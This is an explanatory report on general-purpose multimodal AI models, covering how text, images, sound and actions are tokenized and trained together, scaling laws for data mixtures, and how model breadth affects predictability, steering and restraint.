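# General-purpose multimodal AI models: how breadth affects predictability and control

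## From single-task models to general multimodal ones

General-purpose multimodal AI models accept several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound, and people use them for a wide range of tasks, including many that the developers never listed in advance. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. For most of the history of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn tasks from examples, developers built one model per task. Today a small number of companies train very large models, and their customers use the same model for tax questions, computer code and holiday photographs. This shift has changed what people can know about a model before using it and how far they can direct or restrain it.

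### A classifier and a foundation model

Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious ones. In the older approach, engineers collect thousands of photographs that dermatologists have already labelled and train a neural network on them. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes those numbers until the network's answers match the labels. The resulting classifier is a narrow model, meaning that it does a single task or a small family of tasks. Its input is always a photograph and its output is always one of two labels, so it can be wrong only by picking the wrong label. To estimate how often that will happen, the engineers keep some photographs out of training, run the finished network on them and count the mistakes. The count gives a fair idea of how the classifier will perform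 next month, provided that next month's patients and cameras resemble those in the sample.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and that they or others can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training usually needs no human labels. Developers hide a word in a sentence and have the model guess it. The text itself contains the answer, so they can use far more data without paying anyone to label it. One way to adapt the finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Users can also describe the task in the prompt, the instruction they give the model. The hospital could show such a model a mole and ask whether a doctor ought to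 see it, then have the same model translate the patient's discharge letter.

The hospital can still count the model's mistakes on moles, but nobody can count its mistakes over everything people might ask of it. Bommasani and colleagues observed that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about that of a model others may adapt in unforeseen ways. They also admitted that the field did not clearly understand how foundation models work, when they fail or what they can do. They considered but rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that these systems are unfinished and serve as a base for other products. A flaw in the base can therefore appear in every product built on it.

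### Breadth, prediction and control

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text or speech. A multimodal model handles more than one. Generality is the range of tasks and modalities that a model handles competently, not how well it does any one of them. An assistant that plays mediocre chess but also drafts contracts and reads bar charts is much more general than a chess program that beats every grandmaster. A model can learn new tasks without gaining modalities, as when a text-only model learns to write code.

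Predictability is how well people can forecast what a model will be able to do and how it will behave. A developer predicts an ability if it correctly forecasts, before training begins, that its next model will pass a bar exam. A bank can predict its assistant's behaviour if it knows roughly how often the assistant will misquote an interest rate.

Arguments about whether general models are controllable often go wrong because the two sides mean different things by "control". Controllability covers steering, restraint and the ability to stop or correct a system that is already running. Steering means getting a model to produce the particular output the user wants, such as a drawing of a lighthouse at dusk with no people in it. Restraint means reliably preventing a model from doing what its developer has forbidden. A model under good restraint will not explain how to make a nerve agent, however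 the user words the request, even if the user submits it as a photograph of handwriting. The ability to stop or correct a system matters when, for example, an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with the help of other software) starts deleting the wrong files. The operator should be able to halt it and change its instructions.

Breadth may strengthen some kinds of control over a model and weaken others. A foundation model is easier to steer than the mole classifier, because it can change task when given a one-sentence instruction, whereas the classifier needs new labels and another round of training. But the classifier has little that needs restraining, since its only ability is the one its owners gave it. A general model may have picked up dangerous chemistry from its training data, and someone has to discover that and then block it in every modality the model accepts.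 The power to stop or correct a model probably depends less on breadth itself than on what the operators have connected the model to, although broad models are the ones people find useful enough to connect to email accounts and robots.

### The road to 2024

In the 1990s and 2000s, learning algorithms already inferred from examples how to do a task. But according to Bommasani and colleagues, work on images and language still needed specialists to write code that turned raw pixels or words into features an algorithm could use. Around 2010, deep neural networks, which have many layers of processing, began to learn the features as well. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, worked directly on pixels and sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Developers could now use one design for many applications, but they still trained a network for each one.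 They reused networks to some extent by retraining ones that had learned from ImageNet for other visual tasks. However, people had labelled every picture in ImageNet by hand, and the cost of labelling limited how far this approach could go.

Language models got around the limit by learning from unlabelled text. Google's BERT, released in 2018, learned by filling in missing words. Such models were a specialism within language research before 2019, but by 2021 almost every leading language system was adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2. Users could give it a new task just by describing the task in the prompt. This ability, known as in-context learning, is a large part of what makes general models easy to steer, but OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-3 for it and researchers had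 not anticipated it.

In early 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that combined images and text. It was trained on about 400 million images from the internet and learned to match them with their captions. A user could then write any set of categories, and CLIP would sort images into them with no further training. On ImageNet, it was about as accurate as a standard network trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled images. Anyone could now make a classifier for moles by writing two captions, but its accuracy would be unknown until someone tested it.

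DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, pushed breadth further with Gato in May 2022. A single network of about 1.2 billion parameters, small even then, used the same parameters to play Atari video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, mostly from recordings of specialist programs doing them well. The range was impressive but the level was modest, with Gato reaching at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks. Gato also differed from GPT-3 in a way that affects predictability, because its developers chose the 604 tasks and could check them one at a time. Nobody had listed what GPT-3 could do, so its users were still finding out after its release.

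Large language models then began to handle more than text. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that accepted images and text and answered in text, and opened the image feature to ChatGPT's paying users that autumn. Google introduced the first Gemini models in December. It had trained them on images, audio, video and text together from the start, a method known as native multimodal training, whereas others had added vision to a finished language model. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) reported that the largest version beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, including all 20 multimodal ones.

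GPT-4o followed in May 2024. Until then, spoken conversations with ChatGPT had used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The language model received only a transcript, so it could not detect the user's tone of voice or control the tone of the reply. OpenAI replaced the three models with one network that took in and produced speech directly, so users could now ask it to whisper or sing. But this also removed the intermediate transcript, which had been a convenient place to apply a text filter.

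### What the leading models take in and produce in late 2026

After that run of announcements one might expect the strongest models of December 2026 to accept everything and produce everything. They do not.

| Model | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | text, images | text |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | text, images | text |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon (Google) | text, images, video, audio | text |
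| Gemini 4 Live (Google) | text, images, video, audio | speech, text |
| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | text, images, video, audio | video with sound |

According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, all of the company's current models accept text and images and produce text. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same inputs and output for OpenAI's flagship of November 2026, with no support for audio or video, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same range for its immediate predecessor. Gemini 4 accepts more types of input. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* has a single input price covering text, images, video and audio, but the only output it prices for these models is text.

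Flagship models handle hardly more kinds of data than they did in 2023. The first Gemini already took in the same four kinds as Gemini 4, and GPT-6.2 Astra lacks the hearing and speech that OpenAI presented as the main feature of GPT-4o. The models have broadened mostly in the tasks they can do. Even a model that only writes text can send a payment or delete a folder, because other software can carry out its written instructions to click a button or run a program. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists "computer use" among Astra's main improvements, and *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026), a report on the launch of Astra's predecessor, describes a model that works through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does.

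For other kinds of output, developers keep separate models. Gemini Omni Flash is the closest thing in the table to the popular idea of a multimodal system. It accepts all four kinds of data and produces video with sound, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the documents describing each of the company's models, has separate entries for image generation, speech, music, video and robotics. Some of these models are built on a general model. The July 2026 card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for reasoning about physical space, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model's base (Google DeepMind, 2026). Gemini 4 Live, which Google released on 2 December 2026 for spoken conversation, builds mainly on the older Gemini 3 Pro, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*. So a person who talks to Gemini and a person who types to it may be using different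 models under one brand name, and a test result for one model does not automatically hold for the other.

### General-purpose AI and artificial general intelligence

"General-purpose AI" is easy to confuse with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but it describes only the range of tasks a system can do, while AGI also implies a level of performance. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), explains general-purpose AI as AI that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating or generating images. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gato was general-purpose in 2022 but fell far short of any such standard. In September 2026, as Franzen reported, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, though the model cannot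 process audio recordings. The argument about breadth and control does not depend on whether OpenAI is right, because it becomes hard to foresee and restrain what a model does across a thousand tasks well before the model outperforms people at most of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the main international survey of the evidence, is also about general-purpose AI. It drew on more than a hundred experts, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each named a representative to its advisory panel. Its summary, which the law blog post *AI Safety* (2026) reproduces, calls the performance of these systems "jagged" because the leading ones had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some tasks that looked simple. When a person succeeds at a hard task,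 that is decent evidence that they can do easier tasks of the same kind. The inference is much weaker for a jagged model, so a developer who wants to know whether it can do a particular simple task may have to test it on that task.

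## How one network handles text, images, sound and actions

A neural network operates on numbers, so a developer who wants one network to read a letter, look at a photograph and move a robot's arm must turn all three into numbers of the same form. Developers usually do this by turning everything into tokens, the units a model processes. A token may stand for a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a step of a robot's movement. How developers make the tokens and which networks the tokens pass through affect what information reaches the model and where a person can check what a running system is doing.

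### From raw input to tokens

Text is the simplest case. A program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed list, so that "lighthouse" might become "light" and "house". The network stores a vector, a row of perhaps a few thousand numbers, for every piece on the list. Training adjusts these vectors, and pieces that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors.

Software turns an image into tokens by cutting it into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens. Each patch holds 196 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. Developers can feed those numbers straight to the main network, but most first run the image through an encoder, a network that turns raw input into vectors another network can use. Encoders are often trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, so their vectors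 carry information about what a patch shows as well as its colours. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) used an encoder called SigLIP 2 for their experiments on mixing text and pictures. They kept it frozen, which means that training did not change its parameters.

The main network cannot use the encoder's vectors directly, because they may have the wrong length and the network has not learned what their numbers represent. A projection layer multiplies each vector by a grid of adjustable numbers, producing a vector of the same length as those for words. Training sets the grid so that the main network can use the result. Words and patches then share one vector space, and the same arithmetic works on both. The system also adds position information, because a plain row of 256 patches would not show which ones came from the top of the picture.

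Many systems treat video as a series of images. At one frame a second, ten seconds of video come to 2,560 tokens, about as many as an essay of 1,900 words. Some failures happen because information is lost before it reaches the model. If a traffic light flashes between two frames, the flash is missing from the tokens. If software shrinks a contract page to 224 pixels across, the small print is lost, and the model can't recover it by reasoning. A law firm that wants to predict how well a model will read its contracts therefore needs to know the resolution at which the model receives the pages.

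Software cuts a sound recording into short slices, and an audio encoder turns the slices into vectors. *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026), a post by the image and video generation company Black Forest Labs, reports that sound accounts for less than 0.5% of the tokens in a high-definition video.

A robot's movements are more compact still, since a few numbers can describe how far each joint should turn and whether the gripper should close. Tong and colleagues wrote a robot's navigation moves as digits in ordinary text, so their model needed no new parts. Other developers build components specifically for actions. The table of contents of NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3*, a technical report on a model for robots and simulation, lists separate encoders for images and video, for audio and for actions. The robotics company Galaxea trained a tokenizer that converts the movements of differently built robots into a common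 form, so one model can learn from all of them.

### Attention over the mixed sequence

Suppose someone photographs a fuse box and types "Which switch is off?" The main network receives one row of vectors, 256 for the photograph and a few for the question. It passes them through a stack of blocks with the same structure, a design called a transformer.

The first half of each block is attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. From every vector the block computes three others, called a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of each token j, and the closeness of the match sets the weight that j receives:

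weight of j for i ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The block scales the weights so that they add up to one, takes the weighted average of the values and adds the result to token i. The vector for "switch" can then include information from the patches that show switches. The formula is the same whether a vector began as a word or as a patch, so one network can combine the two. The second half of the block, the feed-forward network, then processes each token separately.

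When a network's attention compares every token with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. A single image requires 65,536 comparisons, and the ten-second video, with ten times as many tokens, requires about 6.6 million. This is a major reason developers settle for small frames and low frame rates.

An output head turns the network's final vectors into text, images or movements. The head for text gives a probability to every token on the tokenizer's list. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again for the next. Images usually need a different head, because an image patch is a set of continuous values and not an item on a list. The network starts from random noise and removes it over several passes (25 in the experiments by Tong and colleagues), and a decoder then turns the cleaned vectors into pixels. Either method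 can produce robot movements. Galaxea describes the prevailing design as a model that reads images and text, joined to a separately trained network that produces movements by removing noise. Its own G0.5 instead generates movements and reasoning as tokens in one stream. Galaxea argues that the usual design limits the larger model to supplying context when it should be making the decisions.

### The joint training objective

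Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, called a loss. A network that both writes and draws has two, and Tong and colleagues added them together with weights:

total loss = 1.0 × text loss + 3.0 × image loss

The text loss measures how well the network predicts the next token. At each position the network has the earlier tokens and gives a probability to every possible next one. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, summed over the text:

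text loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In the sentence "The keeper lit the lamp," the prediction of "lamp" adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave that word a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

The image loss comes from a method called flow matching. Software takes the clean vectors of a training image, z₀, and mixes them with random noise, ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

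zₜ = (1 − t) ε + t z₀

When t is 0 the mixture is all noise, and when t is 1 it is the finished image. The network receives the mixture and must predict the direction that leads from the noise to the image, which is z₀ − ε. The loss is the squared distance between its prediction v and the true direction, averaged over many images and many values of t:

image loss = average of ‖v(zₜ, t, context) − (z₀ − ε)‖²

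For example, if one number in an image has a clean value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25, the mixture is −0.1 and the correct direction is 1.2. Three quarters of the way remains, so adding three quarters of 1.2 to −0.1 gives the clean value, 0.8. When the trained network generates a new image, it has no clean image to aim at, so it starts with pure noise and takes many small steps, each in the direction it predicts, with the user's text as context.

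Tong and colleagues chose the weights to keep training stable. The two losses measure different things in different units, so the 3.0 does not mean that pictures matter three times as much as words. *MODUS* (2026), whose model can also produce depth maps, likewise sums a next-token loss and a flow-matching loss.

The two kinds of prediction also need different masks, which are rules about which tokens can use information from which others. Text uses a causal mask, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The whole sentence is already in memory during training, so without the mask the network could copy the next word instead of learning to predict it. Copying would not work when the network writes its own sentence, because the next word does not exist yet.

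The patches of an image have no natural order, and they have to fit together. The left end of a roof, for example, must line up with the right end. The network therefore removes noise from all the patches of a frame at the same time, and each patch can draw on all the others. This does not reveal the finished image, because every patch contains the same proportion of noise. Frames do have an order, so a patch can draw on earlier frames and earlier text but not on later ones, which allows the network to continue a film much as it continues a paragraph. *MODUS · Method walkthrough* describes a further rule for making several pictures of one scene. The patches of an unfinished picture may use each other and any finished picture, but never another unfinished one, because the network was trained with only finished pictures as context.

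### Mixture-of-experts layers

When one network handles every modality, the same parameters have to handle very different data, so an adjustment that improves the next word may make the next image patch worse. One remedy is to share attention but give each modality its own feed-forward networks. Each token still goes through only one feed-forward network per block, so computation stays the same. With this change alone, Tong and colleagues reduced their model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 15.93 to 15.13, and its pictures matched their prompts slightly better. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) cites similar findings from earlier work on models that generate text, images and speech, where using separate networks connected by attention could prevent interference between modalities.

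In a mixture-of-experts layer, training determines which parts of the network process which tokens. The layer replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In one of Tong and colleagues' models, the router chose 16 of 256 experts for each token, so only 1.5 billion of the model's 13.5 billion parameters were used at a time. In their comparison of designs, switching to a mixture of experts lowered perplexity from 15.06 to 12.49. Some of that gain probably comes from having more parameters in total rather than from dividing tokens among experts, because adding experts improved both text and images even when the number used per token stayed fixed.

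Nobody assigned particular experts to images, but the experts specialised anyway. More of them handled mainly text than mainly images, especially in the early layers, while the later layers had more that handled images or both. The model used nearly the same experts to describe images as to generate them (the correlation was at least 0.90 at every depth), so a developer who deleted experts to stop the model generating images would probably also damage its ability to interpret them.

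### A pipeline, an attached encoder or one network

A product can handle text, images, sound and actions in several ways. Suppose a customer phones a bank's assistant and says "Yes, transfer it" in a shaking voice, while someone in the background tells her what to say.

In a pipeline of three models, like ChatGPT's voice mode before GPT-4o, the language model receives the words "Yes, transfer it" and nothing else.

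A developer can also attach encoders to a finished language model. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3 Nano Omni by adding vision and audio encoders to an existing 30-billion-parameter language model. The audio encoder passes on vectors instead of a transcript, and these may or may not preserve the tremor in the customer's voice.

With native multimodal training, the main network can learn to use the tremor if that helps it to predict what follows.

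| Design | Information lost on the way | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of specialist models | Anything missing from the text that one model passes to the next | The text at each handoff, and each model by itself |
| Finished language model with an encoder attached | Anything the encoder discards | The encoder and the language model separately, but the vectors between them are not readable as words |
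| Native multimodal training | Detail lost in cutting up and compressing the input | Inputs, outputs and any reasoning the model writes down |

The pipeline is easier to predict. A bank can test its three models one at a time and, if each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, expect the whole chain to be right about 86% of the time. When something goes wrong, the transcript often shows which model caused the error. The bank can also run a text filter on the transcript. But a transcript can look harmless when the audio was not, and the person reading it cannot tell. The models may also disagree. AI Beat (2026) points out that in robotics each model in such a stack has its own ways of failing, and that one may rate a movement as physically plausible when another does not.

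The distinction between attaching an encoder and training natively is not sharp. Tong and colleagues trained their main network from scratch on text and images together, but their default image encoder, SigLIP 2, was already trained and kept frozen, so their model couldn't use any image information that the encoder discarded. Some developers also add modalities in stages. The essay *The Multimodal Mind* recommends freezing the parts of a model that already work while a new expert learns, say, to produce actions. Robot data is scarce, and freezing keeps the noisy early training on it from damaging skills that took far more data to learn. Freezing should also help with testing, because the model will handle requests that use only the frozen parts as it did before, so the old test results still apply to them.

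### Rho-1, which reads, draws and films

Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) describes a single network of 19 billion parameters, trained from scratch, that understands and generates text, images and video and also takes actions. Reka, an AI company, released the model as a research preview on 5 October 2026. Its tokens run through two parallel streams of blocks. The understanding stream carries text and finished pictures, and the generation stream carries the noisy picture or clip being made. The streams share attention, so the model can use the whole conversation while it generates a picture. The understanding stream ends in a head that outputs text, and the generation stream ends in a head that predicts the path from noise to a clean picture. According to AI Beat, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 has much the same layout, with separate parameters for reasoning and generation and joint attention between them. Tong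 and colleagues found that a learned mixture of experts did better than a fixed split of this kind when they trained from scratch, though they noted that fixed splits had worked well for extending already trained language models.

In Reka's demonstration, Rho-1 handled a single conversation without any other model. A user asked for an aerial view of a striped lighthouse, and Rho-1 generated the image. It then drew a box around the lighthouse, turned the image into a video in which a drone approaches, remade the video in a snowstorm and answered a question about how the two videos differed. Everything Rho-1 read or made stayed in one store of attention keys and values, which grew with each request, so the snowstorm version could draw on the first video itself. In a pipeline, a separate video generator would have received a short text instruction and perhaps a file. Reka objects to pipelines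 because they lose this context and each handoff adds delay.

A single network of this kind should be easier to steer, at least for a user who wants to change one thing in a scene and keep the rest, but it is harder to restrict. When a language model calls a separate image generator, other software can record or block the call, whereas Rho-1 makes no such call. It does produce readable reasoning and a "shot plan" before it draws, but this text may not match what the model then does. For example, before Rho-1 compared the two films, its reasoning described the first as clear and sunny "with falling snow", but its answer left out the snow.

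Reka shortened the waiting times for playback, so the demonstration does not show how fast Rho-1 is. It is also a single session chosen by Reka, so it cannot show how often the model fails. Reka lists actions among the model's abilities, but the demonstration does not include robot control. The list does not include sound, so Rho-1 is narrower in this respect than Gemini Omni Flash.

There is already some evidence against Reka's claim that this kind of unification is the core prerequisite for "physical AGI". A model can evidently move objects without an output head for movement. GPT-6 Astra produces only text, but Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and that on the fifth iteration it produced a remarkably good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image.

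### FLUX 3 Action, a robot model made from a video model

Black Forest Labs began with image models and later moved into robotics. Its *FLUX 3* (2026) introduced a model that learned from images, video and audio together, with video prediction taking more than 95% of the computation. The company argues that a model cannot make a convincing film of a hand lifting a cup without learning something about contact, weight and motion, and that a robot needs the same knowledge. Films are plentiful but recordings of robots at work are scarce, so it makes sense for a model to learn as much as possible from films first.

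The company tried two ways of adding actions. With the robotics firm mimic, it trained a small decoder that turns the video model's internal vectors into actions. It also trained the video model itself to predict actions. Human raters' scores for that model's videos fell by up to 10% at first, then returned to their earlier level after 3,500 training steps. These are the developer's own figures for one model, but they suggest that adding a modality can temporarily disturb existing abilities. A developer who tests a model only before such an addition may miss the change.

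FLUX 3 Action, a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, came out in September 2026. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) explains that the company trained the video model further on video and actions together, then fine-tuned it for a particular robot body. The model takes in camera images, the robot's current state and a written instruction. It outputs the next stretch of movement and a prediction of the video that the cameras will record during that movement. Developers call this a world action model, whereas the more common vision-language-action models, such as π0.5, predict only the movement.

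On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks for a robot arm, FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 42.9% of attempts, compared with 36.8% for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano, another world action model, and 28.0% for π0.5. Predicting video does not guarantee better performance, since two other world action models scored below π0.5 and BiMind, a vision-language-action model, reached 33.3%. Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), an article written by AI agents, reports that in blind trials on a real arm FLUX 3 Action succeeded 28 times out of 30, Cosmos 3 Nano 27 times and π0.5 13 times. The one-trial difference between FLUX 3 Action and Cosmos 3 Nano is too small to rank them. FLUX 3 Action's success rate was 43% in simulation and 93% on the real arm, which shows how little a success rate on one set of tasks predicts the rate on another.

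The predicted video might help with control. An operator could in principle check the frames before the arm moves and stop it if they show a cup falling off the table, which isn't possible with a model that outputs only joint movements. This would work only if the arm then moved as the frames predicted. FLUX 3 Action plans about two seconds of movement at a time, and one version needs only about a twentieth of a second of computing on a data-centre chip for each second of motion. No person can review video that fast, so another program would have to do the checking.

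Black Forest Labs also tested hybrids in which a large reasoning model does the planning and a fast action model moves the robot. It found that fast control produced up to 54% more successes per dollar. These hybrids are pipelines of separate models, so if the plan goes to FLUX 3 Action as a written instruction, an operator can again read, filter or block it. But the action model then receives only as much of the reasoning model's knowledge of the scene as the instruction can express.

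## What happens when different kinds of data are trained together

A single network avoids the loss of information between separate models. Developers who train one on all kinds of data also hope that each kind will improve the model's handling of the others. For example, they hope that training on film will make it better at answering written questions about the layout of a room.

Tong and colleagues give two reasons for training on more than text. First, high-quality text is finite and developers have nearly used it up, while video is plentiful. Second, text is a compressed description of the world. A sentence about a cup falling off a table leaves out nearly everything that a video of the fall would show.

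Researchers can test whether breadth improves performance in each modality by comparing models trained with and without a second modality. They have to choose whether to keep text or computation equal, because a multimodal model given the same amount of text gets more training overall, and one given the same amount of computation gets less text. A finding of "no harm to language" is therefore weaker evidence when the multimodal model had extra computation.

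### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's training loss from its size and amount of data. Researchers often use a form named after Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

L is the loss, which for text is averaged over the tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because no model can always predict which word a writer will choose next. A sets how much loss is added when the model is small, and a sets how quickly that added loss shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for a shortage of data. Researchers find these five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses.

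With the invented values E = 1.7, A = 300, B = 1,600, and a = b = 1/3, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 64 billion tokens has a size penalty of 0.3 and a data penalty of 0.4, so its loss is 2.40.

| Training tokens (invented example) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 128 billion | 0.30 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 256 billion | 0.30 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

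The first doubling of the training data lowers perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, from 11.0 to about 10.2. The second doubling requires twice as much additional data and lowers perplexity by less. Halving the data penalty takes eight times the data, and no amount of data brings this model's loss below 2.0, because adding data does not reduce the size penalty.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less data. Under the formula, the best number of tokens grows as C to the power a/(a + b) and the best model size as C to the power b/(a + b), where C is the budget. In the invented example both powers are one half, so a developer with four times the budget should double the model size and the number of tokens. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted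 a and b at 0.34 each for text, which gives the same even split.

A multimodal model has a separate loss for each modality. If adding images lowers the text loss, knowledge has transferred from images to text. If it raises the text loss, the two modalities are competing. The formula predicts only the loss, which can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear without warning.

### Adding video and captions to 520 billion tokens of text

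Most multimodal models are built from a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell which abilities came from joint training and which were already there. Tong and colleagues therefore trained their models from scratch. They trained one on 520 billion tokens of web text, and the others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal data was raw video for one model, captioned images for another, and for a third a mixture of video, captioned images and recordings of movement labelled with actions.

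On web text held back from training, the model that also learned from video did slightly better than the text-only model. Training with captioned images gave the worst text performance of any mixture. The team traced this to the wording of the captions, which differs from that of ordinary web pages. Of the several sets of captions they compared, those least like web text reduced text performance the most. But developers can't just leave captions out, because the model needs them to learn to describe images and to draw them on request.

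This gain did not extend to a second collection of text, less like the training data, on which every multimodal mixture did slightly worse than text alone. The multimodal models had also processed twice as many tokens. Based on the scaling law, another 520 billion tokens of new text would probably have helped language more than the video did, but developers are running short of new text. In a separate comparison at 10²¹ operations, the multimodal model had a lower (better) perplexity than the text-only model in the ordinary design, 13.3 against 13.6, but a higher one when both used a mixture of experts, 12.3 against 12.0.

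The benefit in the other direction was much clearer. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the images the model generated. To test how well models answer questions about pictures, the team compared a model trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions with models trained on only 20 billion, plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All the mixed models did better, including the one whose extra data was video without words.

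Navigation followed the same pattern. The model saw four frames from a robot's camera and a movement, and had to predict the next view. A planner could then try out 120 possible routes in the model's predictions and choose those that ended nearest to a goal picture. Replacing half of a 100-billion-token diet of navigation data with general material improved the planned routes, and raw video helped most. When the team held training at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data, performance levelled off at about 1%. Most of the ability evidently came from general training, with a little navigation data to connect it to the robot's movements. (Whether a narrow skill can do without broad data altogether is a separate question.)

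This transfer helps with steering, since the model also responded to free-form commands, such as "get out of the shadow!", that were unlike the commands in its training data. But it also makes the model's abilities harder to predict. A developer who finds almost no navigation data in a training set could wrongly conclude that the model will be poor at navigating.

### Separate optima for language and vision

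Two modalities that do not harm each other may still call for different models. Tong and colleagues found that the best amount of image data grew faster with the computing budget than the best amount of text. The ratio of image data to text would need to be 14 times as high for a model of 100 billion parameters as for one of 1 billion, and 51 times as high for one of a trillion. The developer must then either undertrain the model on images or use more computing power on text than is efficient. A mixture of experts halved the gap between the two growth rates, because it increased language's need for data as well.

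Other teams found different balances between model size and data. Khandelwal and colleagues trained 268 mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio. They found an even split between size and data for text and images, while audio gained more from a larger model. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both its language and its multimodal objectives benefited more from larger models than from more data.

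| Study | Best text data grows as | Best image data grows as | What the image loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary network | C^0.53 | C^0.63 | Error in generating images |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | C^0.59 | C^0.64 | Error in generating images |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | Error in predicting image tokens and captions |
| Wu and colleagues | C^0.35 | C^0.31 to C^0.38 | Error in predicting text that accompanies images |

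Part of the disagreement comes from the difference shown in the last column, because a network that generates an image has far more to predict than one that only describes it. The teams also used different tokenizers and data. Khandelwal and colleagues warn against treating their own constants as universal, and the table supports this warning. Developers can use a scaling law to forecast a planned model's loss well, but each has to refit it for its own design.

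### Where modalities compete

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a team from Meta and the University of Oxford studied when modalities help or hurt each other. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images, and the team made the images progressively harder. Compared with training on text alone, adding squares of solid colour lowered text perplexity by 0.21, while real photographs raised it by 0.08 and video raised it by 0.05. The team concluded that modalities always benefit each other somewhat, but that rich material takes up so much of the network's capacity that competition outweighs the benefit.

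It is surprising that training on blank squares helps a model write text. The extra tokens alone do not seem to explain the improvement, because a control run that included the second modality but ignored its loss behaved much like single-modality training. The video result also conflicts with that of Tong and colleagues, whose models trained for ten times as long on a different video collection. The differences are small in both experiments, so the safest conclusion seems to be that video neither helps nor harms text much.

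The team then varied which parts of the network the two modalities shared. When they shared everything, text perplexity was 0.27 higher than with training on text alone. When they shared attention but had separate feed-forward networks, it was 0.21 lower. Separating attention as well reduced the improvement to 0.05, and separating everything eliminated it. The team attributed this pattern to shared attention letting one modality benefit from the other, while the feed-forward networks do work specific to each. However, the team paired real text with solid colours to make the differences visible, so the effects may differ in size for photographs.

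Khandelwal and colleagues put competition into the scaling law itself. They replace the data count D for each modality with an effective count:

effective data = unique tokens × repetition factor × exp(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the shares of training tokens that belong to the other two modalities, and v₁ and v₂ measure their influence, which is negative if they interfere. The influence of images on text was −0.56. If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, images make up one eleventh of the mixture, and the model learns text as if it had about 50 billion fewer text tokens. Images interfered more with audio (−0.80), while audio had no reliable effect on text or images.

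A similar correction reduces the model's effective size. A modality that makes up a tenth of the training tokens benefits from 66% of the parameters if it is text, 47% if it is images and only 19% if it is audio. A voice feature trained on a small share of a large data mixture may therefore perform much worse than you would expect from the model's size.

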